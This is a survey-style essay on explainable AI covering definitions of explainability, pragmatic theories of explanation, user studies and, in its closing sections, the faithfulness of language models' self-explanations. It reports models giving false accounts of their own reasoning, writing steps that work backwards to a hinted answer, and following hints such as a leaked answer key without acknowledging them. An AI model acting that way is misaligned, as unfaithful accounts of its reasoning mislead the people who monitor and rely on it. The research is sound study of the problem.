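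A doctor who knows no machine learning may need a more detailed explanation than an engineer does, so explanations should not automatically become less detailed as the audience becomes less technical. Suppose a system warns that a patient may be developing heart failure. According to Gilpin and colleagues, the doctor will want to know the relevant factors in order of importance, how the patient compares with others, and how the prognosis would change if some of the factors changed. The engineer can often manage with a partial explanation, because she can run experiments on the model and may only need a clue to where a fault lies. Gilpin and colleagues argue this from examples and did not measure what doctors and engineers need.

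Sokol and Flach combine these ideas in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background knowledge)

A person comes to understand a model by reasoning about transparent information, using what she already knows. To use a drawing of a small decision tree, she needs technical knowledge to follow its branches and knowledge of the field to understand its questions. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training wrongly assumed that the question at the top of a tree was the most important one. If a tree is too large for anyone to reason about, an algorithm can do some of the reasoning, for example by finding a similar case that the tree treats differently. Sokol and Flach's title describes explainability as "in the mind of the beholder", but the reasoning has to start from information about the model, so not every opinion about it is equally good.

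### What it means to understand

Bohlender and Köhl's definition depends on the word "understand", which they deliberately leave open. They suggest that each group has its own authority on what produces understanding. Computer scientists can judge for themselves what makes them understand a system, whereas designers may need psychologists' help to find out what makes ordinary users understand it. But they also insist that feeling one understands is not enough. This is in tension with letting computer scientists judge for themselves, since they too can be wrong about their own understanding.

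In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding by what a person can do. They distinguish six groups of abilities, which the loan program can illustrate.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The loan officer can tell that the output means "refuse" |
| Assessing | She notices that the refusal rests on another customer's late payment |
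| Predicting | She can say what the program will do with the next application |
| Intervening | The applicant pays down her debt to get the loan, or the engineer changes the rule |
| Explaining | The loan officer can tell the applicant what led to the refusal |
| Designing | The engineer can specify the parts of a suitable program and how they work together |

The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order isn't strict, since someone may be able to explain how a program reached an output without knowing enough about lending to assess whether the output was reasonable. Speith and colleagues don't think everyone should aim for the hardest abilities. In their main example, a company uses AI to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether the system used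 facts such as her sex. An outside auditor must also be able to predict that the system will remain fair, and a developer who finds that it is unfair must be able to intervene.

This proposal makes a claim of explainability much easier to check. "Loan officers understand the program" is vague, but a lender can test whether loan officers correctly predict the program's decisions on 20 new applications. The proposal also shows how the audience definition overlaps with the others. The applicant can learn how to intervene by reading a counterfactual explanation, while the engineer usually needs to know the program's steps.

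*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) offers a test with three conditions. The audience must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, the explanation must be reasonably accurate, and the right answers must not come from luck. The last condition matters because a person who guesses between two options is right half the time. With five such questions, the chance of guessing them all correctly falls to one in 32.

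Kim imagines a bank that investigates a black mortgage applicant's complaint by submitting ten equally qualified fake applications. The system accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from black applicants. The bank eventually finds that the system has linked African American names to poor districts and poor districts to missed repayments. To test whether the applicant understands this explanation, Kim would ask him what would have happened if his name had sounded more like a white person's. The right answer is that he would have been more likely to get the mortgage.

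However, the applicant could give that answer after hearing only the results for the ten applications, without knowing anything about districts or repayments. The question tests whether he understands the system's sensitivity to names. The bank would need other questions to find out whether he understands why names affect its output.

Speith and colleagues also discuss an objection to defining understanding by abilities at all. The philosopher Maya Krishnan holds that such abilities are more plausibly a result of being able to interpret a system than what interpreting it consists in. For example, someone may understand a program well but be unable to explain it because she can't speak, and someone else may repeat an explanation without grasping it. Speith and colleagues reply that they are offering a useful way to study understanding, not a theory of its nature, and that testers can catch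 parroting by asking people to rephrase the explanation or apply it to new cases. This reply is reasonable for researchers who want to compare explanations, but it means that a good test score is only evidence of understanding.

### Pragmatic theories of explanation

The audience definition comes from an older dispute in the philosophy of science. On the traditional view, whether a theory explains a fact depends only on the theory and the fact, just as the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who can follow it. Kim gives the example of a small boy who asks a medical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome and receives a scientific paper about chromosomes. On the traditional view, the boy has a correct explanation that he can't understand. On a pragmatic view, the researcher hasn't given him a good explanation, because a good explanation has to suit the person who asked.

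In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) defends a pragmatic theory of explanation, in which the word "explains" is "radically context-dependent", somewhat as "I" refers to different people depending on who says it. AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists the three elements he finds in a why-question: a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines which answers are relevant. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "me and not my neighbour" or "refuse me and not offer me a smaller loan". She may also want the lender's reasons for its policy, while an engineer who asks the same question wants the steps the program ran.

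Van Fraassen illustrates the last element with a story, also found in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprint from his book. A guest asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow. His host explains that he built the tower 175 feet high in 1930 because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A servant later says that the host really chose the height so that the shadow would reach a particular terrace. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, but in the servant's account the shadow seems to explain the height.

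Critics reply that the host's desire for a shadow of that length, not the shadow itself, explains why he built the tower so high. The height then explains the shadow in the usual way. This reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out, seems right. The change in the listener's interests changed which fact needs explaining, but it did not reverse cause and effect.

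Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a broader objection in 1987. They argued that if van Fraassen places no limits on what counts as relevant, any truth can explain any other. An astrologer could then explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out astrology as a relevant answer to a scientific question. But then science mostly determines what counts as an explanation, and his theory gives little help when scientists accept a model but disagree about whether it explains anything. AI researchers often disagree in this way, for example when they accept a feature attribution's scores but dispute whether the scores explain the decision.

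The other classic pragmatic account is Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983). Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker says something intending to make a matter understandable to an audience. This is close to the dictionary definition that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted, and it raises the same question of whether a sincere attempt is enough or the audience must understand.

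### Páez on understanding AI

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, brought these questions to AI, but he did not simply apply van Fraassen's or Achinstein's theory, because he thinks both lack any objectivity. He keeps the traditional requirement that an explanation must be true, and argues that nobody can explain the decisions of opaque models in that sense. He therefore wants researchers to aim instead for understanding, which people can gain from representations that are not literally true.

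A subway map changes the distances between stations but shows the right lines, stops and intersections. Páez thinks a simplified model of a black box can help people in the same way if it is close enough to the original and if users can follow it and know where it stops being reliable. How close it must be depends on the user. A doctor or parole officer isn't expected to become a computer scientist, whereas a physics student is expected to work towards the experts' explanations.

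Páez's case for giving up on true explanations now looks too strong. He argued that nobody can trace a deep network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it, and mentioned the randomness in training. But that randomness doesn't prevent anyone from studying the finished network, and researchers have since traced some of the steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. Their method often fails, though, so people will still need simplified models for most purposes.

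Páez's pragmatic approach also gives weight to what happens inside the model. He argues that someone who knows only how outputs vary with inputs is treating the model as an oracle, and has little basis for predicting what it will do when conditions change. In his view, understanding one decision requires at least some understanding of the model that produced it. This is a good argument against relying on a few tests, but it is less convincing against thorough testing. Páez himself says that people begin to understand how a system works by adjusting an input and watching the effects.

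### Objections to the audience definition

Suppose a lender trains all its loan officers to read the program's log. By Bohlender and Köhl's definition, the program may then have become explainable to loan officers, which seems odd because nobody has changed its code.

The oddness disappears if "explainable" is short for "explainable to someone". A letter in Portuguese becomes readable to a person who learns Portuguese, even though the letter hasn't changed. Teaching two loan officers to read the log would not make it explainable to loan officers as a group, because the typical loan officer still couldn't read it. But a lender could exploit the definition by declaring that its target group is the people who passed the course. Anyone who relies on a claim of explainability should therefore insist that the lender name the group before running the test.

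A more serious worry is that a false but pleasing story would count as an explanation. Kim asks why we shouldn't hypnotise cancer doctors if the aim is to make them trust a system's diagnoses. Bohlender and Köhl can answer that a faithful explanation has to carry true information, so *M*, the source of the explanation, must be reliable and presumably needs deep access to the system. Still, a letter could give the applicant some true information and mislead them about the rest. Their definition excludes such a letter only if "understand" already means "understand correctly".

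Leue and colleagues first define an explanation, as Bohlender and Köhl do, only in terms of understanding. They then revise the definition to require "provably correct" information that measurably helps a representative member of the audience understand what is being explained, in a given context and for a given goal. To count as correct, an explanation must follow from models of the system and its surroundings that are themselves provably correct.

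This would exclude the pleasing story, but it may also exclude too much. Leue and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, and engineers may well have a provably correct model of its control software. For a large neural network, engineers have the exact parameters but no proven account at a level that most people could follow. Leue and colleagues admit that models of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct, because they involve idealisations. They also concede that an explanation doesn't strictly need to be correct, which is hard to reconcile with making correctness part of the definition. They support the change with two imagined traffic scenarios, in which a passenger and an ambulance driver receive advice about their routes, and not with user tests.

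Kim's requirement of reasonable accuracy is more practical. An explanation has to be accurate about whatever its audience will rely on. The letter to the loan applicant can leave out the order in which the program checks L and D, because the order doesn't affect what she should do. But the letter can't say that the lender refuses everyone with a late payment, because she might then give up.

Engineers may object that the definition gives them no clear design target. They can count the rules in a program or measure how much its output changes when an input changes, but they can't tell from the code whether a loan officer will understand the program. The literature on what people want from explanations offers limited help. Langer and colleagues found over two dozen aims, from fairness to usability, in more than 100 publications, but most of these publications only claim that explanations would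 serve those aims.

Leue and colleagues try to fill this gap with a list of requirements for systems that explain themselves. Such a system must be able to produce explanations and adapt their presentation, content, timing and scope to the audience. But the list is very general, and they say it isn't complete.

Abilities are a better target. A lender could require that nine out of ten loan officers find at least eight of ten errors planted in a set of applications. Kim similarly suggests that regulators set a minimum score for each field. Engineers would then know what counts as success, but they would have to test people to find out whether they had achieved it. If too few people passed, the engineers wouldn't know from the result whether to change the model, the explanation or the training course.

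### A rival definition or an added condition

The audience definition may be a third rival to the mechanism and sensitivity definitions, or it may only add a condition to them. Sokol and Flach's formula suggests that it adds a condition. The transparent information has to come from somewhere, such as the program's steps or tests of its inputs, and a particular person must then be able to reason about it. The mechanism definition already includes a minimal version of this condition, because it requires that *someone*, in practice usually a specialist, understand the internal steps. On this view, the audience definition only requires people to name the audience they had been assuming.

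The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims about an audience's interests. The first, which everyone can accept, is that they determine which question the audience asks. The second, which is far more controversial, is that they also determine whether an answer explains the matter once the question is fully specified. If interests only select the question, an engineer and an applicant can ask different things about a refusal and still need true answers about the program's steps or its sensitivity to inputs. Van Fraassen appears to make the second, stronger claim, and someone who agrees with him should regard the audience definition as a rival to the definitions based on mechanism and sensitivity.

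Another reason to call it a rival, independent of van Fraassen, is that some questions are about neither a system's internal steps nor its inputs. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The passenger may need to know that the car did this to save a life, while a court may want to know who was responsible. Bohlender and Köhl's definition allows such questions, since *X* can be any aspect of a system that somebody fails to understand.

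The refused applicant might also ask why the lender has this rule. Suppose the lender truthfully replies that borrowers with both problems have defaulted three times as often as borrowers with one. If she understands the reply, the lender has explained its rule to her. Someone who treats the audience definition as an added condition would say that this justifies the lender's policy but doesn't explain the program. Someone who treats it as a rival definition can accept the reply as an explanation of the program to her, because she wanted to understand the program's rule.

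## Experiments on whether explanations give people understanding

Experiments can test whether an applicant understands a lender's reply. They can also test whether people come to understand a model by seeing its internal steps or seeing how its outputs change when its inputs change.

Researchers measure understanding in two ways. Some ask people how well they understand a model, which measures felt understanding. Others set a task, such as predicting the model's next output, which measures tested understanding. Barez and colleagues give a formula for how much an explanation improves people's predictions on cases they have not yet seen:

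utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If loan officers correctly predict 70 per cent of a program's decisions with an explanation and 60 per cent without one, the explanation's utility is 0.1. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this prediction task. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

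People's sense of how well they understand something can be a poor guide to how well they do when tested. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model felt that they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

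### Visible and hidden formulas

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments. Across four experiments, 3,800 paid online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, including the multiplier for each input, and others saw only the price it predicted. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. For ordinary apartments, all versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

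The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who could see the eight-input formula had the model's complete mechanism and could have worked out each answer with a calculator, but they did worst, behind even those who had seen no formula.

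The last two apartments were included to test whether people noticed mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see that multiplier gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, although one might expect seeing it to make them suspicious.

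Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, 800 people saw only models with two inputs, and some also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the formula again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when there was one.

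The short formula helped people predict the model's output, one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list, but it didn't help them assess whether that output was sensible. The formula could still be useful for finding faults. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and knew where it would go wrong. They were looking for a weakness and had time to think, whereas the participants were working through a series of apartments.

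People's stated confidence did not match their behaviour either. In the first experiment, participants who could see the two-input formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than participants who could not see the eight-input formula, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by accepting the model's price.

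### Data scientists and their own tools

The participants in those experiments were not experts, and their lack of training might explain the results. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using two standard tools. One was SHAP, whose scores describe a model's sensitivity to its inputs. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. A chart of the curve for age, for example, shows everything the model does with age, so a GAM is readable in the way the mechanism definition requires.

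Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The task contained six problems that data scientists often face. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. On average, the 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

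The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Roughly half saw the tools' real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared the most important. When asked what the scores represented, only 5.6 per cent described them accurately for the chart of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent for the chart of the whole model. About half did not understand the scores, and many of these people mistook them for the model's predictions.

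People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less likely to call it ready for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

Describing a score is a hard test, and people who fail it may still learn something from a chart. The survey also had easier multiple-choice questions, such as which input ranked third. People using the GAM did better on these than those using SHAP, which is modest evidence that a readable model is easier to explain than a black box with scores attached. Confidence also correlated with accuracy (0.49), so how well people felt they understood was some indication of whether they could read the charts, even though most did not know what the scores meant.

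*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more favourable results. Most of its ten participants, all practitioners, successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was before the model saw any evidence. But the wider evidence resembles Kaur and colleagues' results. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and lay users trusted explanation tools too much and misjudged the data and the model.

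### Students who trusted unlabelled numbers

Technical training may even create new ways to misread an explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students taking a university course in AI with 83 online participants who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone imagined being stranded on another planet while three robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but each had a different kind of commentary:

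- The first gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- The second announced each move, as in "I will move right".
- The third displayed a row of numbers without labels.

The numbers were estimates of how good each available move was. They came directly from the program that controlled all three robots, which always chose the move with the highest estimate. The reasons in ordinary language came from a separate system that produces plausible accounts of a move, as if a person had made it. A supporter of the mechanism definition would therefore say the numbers were closest to a real explanation.

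Both groups found the numbers the least understandable, but the students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many students thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, including some who admitted they did not know what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the highest number marked the chosen move, but the numbers could not have shown them why that move was better. Some participants without AI training were impressed because they could not follow the numbers, and one described their "mystery and aura of higher intelligence".

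Ehsan and colleagues measured only people's impressions, so we can't tell from this study which group understood the robots better. The study also doesn't show that the estimates are a bad explanation, because the researchers deliberately left off the labels. It does show that people with technical training can believe an explanation has value they haven't found in it. The students' favourite commentary was also the one least connected to how the robots chose their moves, so the explanation people like best may not be the most faithful.

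### Understanding the explanation or the model

An applicant can understand the sentence "you would have got the loan if you had owed £4,000 less" without understanding the lender's program. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked separately about understanding the explanation and understanding the model. Their study involved 39 hospital nurses and physicians and a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours.

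Each clinician considered five realistic but artificial patients, all at high risk, and saw three explanations for each. An attribution scored the readings that had raised the risk. A counterfactual showed how the readings would have to change, such as a lower heart rate and higher blood pressure, to take the patient out of the top 5 per cent for risk. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, almost whatever the other readings were. The clinicians rated whether they understood each explanation and whether it had increased their understanding of the model, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They also ranked the five most important signs of risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

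| Explanation | Understood the explanation | Understood the model better | Average changes to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure, but their advantage on both kinds of understanding was small and was no longer significant when the clinicians rated each type of explanation again at the end.

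The two kinds of felt understanding were close together, so clinicians who could follow an explanation generally also felt that they had learned how the model worked. The study did not test whether they were right. The network used 55 kinds of information, and a typical explanation mentioned between four and six, so a clinician might fully understand a counterfactual and still be unable to predict what the network would do with the next patient. The changes to the rankings show that explanations influenced what clinicians thought about a patient, but misleading explanations could have done that too.

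Clinicians who began with more trust in machine learning also reported understanding the explanations better, by 0.34 for each extra point of trust. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that people's ratings of their own understanding may partly reflect their attitude to the technology. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports don't always match objective measures.

Researchers still often rely on self-reports. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. People who thought their system explained itself well also tended to say they understood it, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about AI. Both measures are opinions, and Rehman notes that users may overestimate their understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also studies perceived understanding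 and perceived trust, in this case for explanations written by language models.

### Recent tests and conflicting results

Recent studies that test understanding suggest that the benefits depend on the kind of explanation and on who receives it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human resources managers read a dashboard that recommended job candidates and answered questions about it. Adding the factors behind a recommendation helped only the managers who knew a lot about AI. Adding the model's detailed criteria lowered scores at every level of AI knowledge. The eight-input formula also gave people more of the model than they could use. Counterfactuals either did not help or lowered scores.

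Counterfactuals also did badly in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions in which participants given counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than those given feature-based ones. However, the participants were judging other people's loans, and an applicant might find a counterfactual about her own loan much more useful.

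Older research is more favourable to these methods. *AIDE* (2024) summarises a review by Rong and colleagues, who found studies in which attributions, highlighted images and counterfactuals improved measured comprehension. Results were mixed on whether showing people a readable model instead of a black box helped. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) draws a less encouraging conclusion from the same review, that results on understanding, trust and performance are often inconsistent.

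One reason may be that "tested understanding" covers very different tests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a price, and Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe a score. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise had to pick the most accurate of three models after studying explanations of their outputs. Someone could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Some areas have few tests of any kind. Most earlier studies of explanations given in conversation had collected only opinions, so *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) gave people a prediction task.

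Some researchers now use a language model instead of a person to make the predictions, because it is quicker and cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a "judge" (in this field, often a language model) predicted whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after one input changed. It was right 53 per cent of the time when given only SHAP scores and 58 per cent when also given a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always answering "rise" would have been right 47 per cent of the time.

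Such results may not apply to people. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can bypass the explanation. It can, for example, work out the answer from the input alone. The results also depend on which model stands in for people. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), one set of explanations helped weaker models predict another model's behaviour but misled stronger ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models, which is safer.

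### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used small models. The results might be more worrying for that reason, because people struggled even with a linear formula with eight inputs, which is far simpler than a large neural network. But a good account of a large network would describe a few steps in words, as in the Dallas example, and people might find that easier to follow than eight multipliers.

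Participants also had little reason to try hard. Everyone in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 no matter how accurate their guesses were, so few probably did eight multiplications for each apartment. A loan officer who could lose her job over a bad decision might take more care.

Participants also had only short exposure, about half an hour for those in Ehsan and colleagues' study and about three-quarters of an hour for the clinicians and the data scientists in the survey. Kaur and colleagues accept that longer studies might find different behaviour. People who use a tool every day may learn what its scores mean, but they may also stop looking at them closely. The data scientists' mistakes are harder to attribute to inexperience, because many already knew the kind of tool they were using.

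### Whether seeing the workings is sufficient or necessary

Despite these limits, the experiments show that people can see a model's workings and still not understand it. People shown the eight-input formula, which was the model's whole mechanism, predicted its output less accurately than people shown none of it. A list of sensitivities is not enough either, since most of the data scientists given SHAP charts could not say what the scores meant.

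Supporters of the mechanism and sensitivity definitions can accept both results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues understood their formula, so the model was explainable under the mechanism definition regardless of whether the participants understood it. The experiments undermine the common inference that if a model is explainable in either of those senses, its users will understand it.

Seeing a model's mechanism does not seem to be necessary for predicting its output. People who saw only examples of apartments and the model's predicted prices predicted its output better than people who were shown its long formula. But a prediction task can hardly show that knowledge of input-output sensitivity is unnecessary, because it measures that knowledge. Someone who can predict how a model will respond to new inputs knows something about how its outputs depend on its inputs, even if she learned it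 from examples rather than from a tool.

For the same reason, a good score on a prediction task doesn't show that someone knows the mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that structures inside a network could be used to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even when the network did not use those structures to carry out the rule. Bohlender and Köhl's test of whether people can repair a fault may be better. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have an explanation.

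According to the same 2025 paper, researchers who study networks' internals rarely even test whether their explanations predict outputs on new data.

Technical competence gives some protection against misreading, but it is unreliable. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. The list of influencing factors helped only the managers who knew most about AI. But one survey participant with four years' experience saw the rearranged charts and reported no "red flags". A data scientist may also know exactly what a SHAP score measures but lack the medical knowledge to notice an absurd result that a nurse would spot at once.

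## Language models that explain themselves in words

A language model can write about its own answers, and a nurse who can't interpret a chart of SHAP scores can read what it writes. A lender that used one to assess applications could ask it for a decision and a reason together, without a separate explanation tool. Whether the reason explains the decision depends on which of the three definitions is used.

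A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it may answer first and give reasons when someone asks. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and whatever it has already written becomes part of the input for the next one, so written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes first. Reasons given afterwards may still describe correctly how the model reached the answer.

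Neither kind of text is guaranteed to match the model's computation, and some definitions of explainability don't require a match. Mumuni and Mumuni report that people generally take "explainability" to mean a model's ability to provide explicit descriptions of what informs its decisions. A fluent but false description might seem to meet that definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who count chains of thought among post-hoc explanations, are stricter and argue that, in most cases, an explanation presented as reflecting a model must be verifiably consistent with it.

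### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds two numbers with what happened inside the model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit. The researchers traced the features on each route.

One path estimated the size of the sum: features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computed the last digit: features for a number ending in 9 fed into a "lookup" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these make 95 the most likely sum, since the next closest numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are further from 92.

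The lookup feature was also active in text outside arithmetic exercises. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses these features to work out last digits.

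The researchers then gave the model the sum in conversation and asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same features behind the answer as before, so the new phrasing had not made the model switch to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying. It learns to do sums differently, as training adjusts its parameters until the answers are right, so its explanations need not match its method. Other models may add in other ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers, a method that a textbook account of carrying would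 not describe either.

### Three verdicts on carrying the one

Under the mechanism definition, most of the model's account fails. The account is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit. It also describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens separately, but the researchers instead found that the model estimated the whole sum. Their method reveals only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out carrying elsewhere.

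The account of carrying does better under the sensitivity definition, at least at first. Someone who believed it would predict that changing 59 to 58 changes the answer to 94, and she would be right whenever the model adds correctly. But anyone who can add would predict the same without reading the account. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness by how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions on related inputs, much like Barez and colleagues' measure of utility. The account of carrying fails that test for an adult who can already add, because it doesn't improve her predictions.

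The model's explanation might even mislead a user about the mistakes the model can make. A person who adds in columns and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake with 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. A model that relies on an estimate instead could be off by ten on either sum if the estimate were bad enough.

Under the audience-relative definition, whether the model's text counts as an explanation depends on what the reader wants to understand. The text is a good explanation for a child who wants to know why 36 and 59 make 95, but a false one for an engineer who wants to know how the model arrived at 95. If the definition excludes explanations that satisfy the reader but are false, the text explains addition to the child but doesn't explain the model to anyone.

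The explanation a model gives after answering can also be right. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model chose visual disturbances, then wrote that her condition strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were already active when the model chose its answer. When the researchers suppressed them, its most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of a different illness. The reason the model gave was therefore one of the real causes of its answer.

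A reader can't reliably tell true accounts of a model's reasoning from false ones by how they sound. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts two examples. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it had active features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it gave the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that one had taken place. When they hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

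### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers need a few hours to understand the features behind even a short prompt, so most tests of written reasoning change the input instead. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a common procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
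4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used this procedure in 2025 and found rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, rarely had any effect and contained no words for the reasoning to acknowledge. The other five influenced 10,276 answers, about a third of the runs in which they appeared. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel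 of three language models judged the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (word search, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking tags around the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
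| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. Individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

The choice of judge made a large difference. The professor hint had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate with Claude as judge and the highest with the word search. The word search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion, claims to set it aside, and then builds a case for the same wrong answer, the word search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a reader who wants to know why the answer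 changed might well not.

Results also differ between studies of the same model. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. It would therefore be a mistake to quote any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

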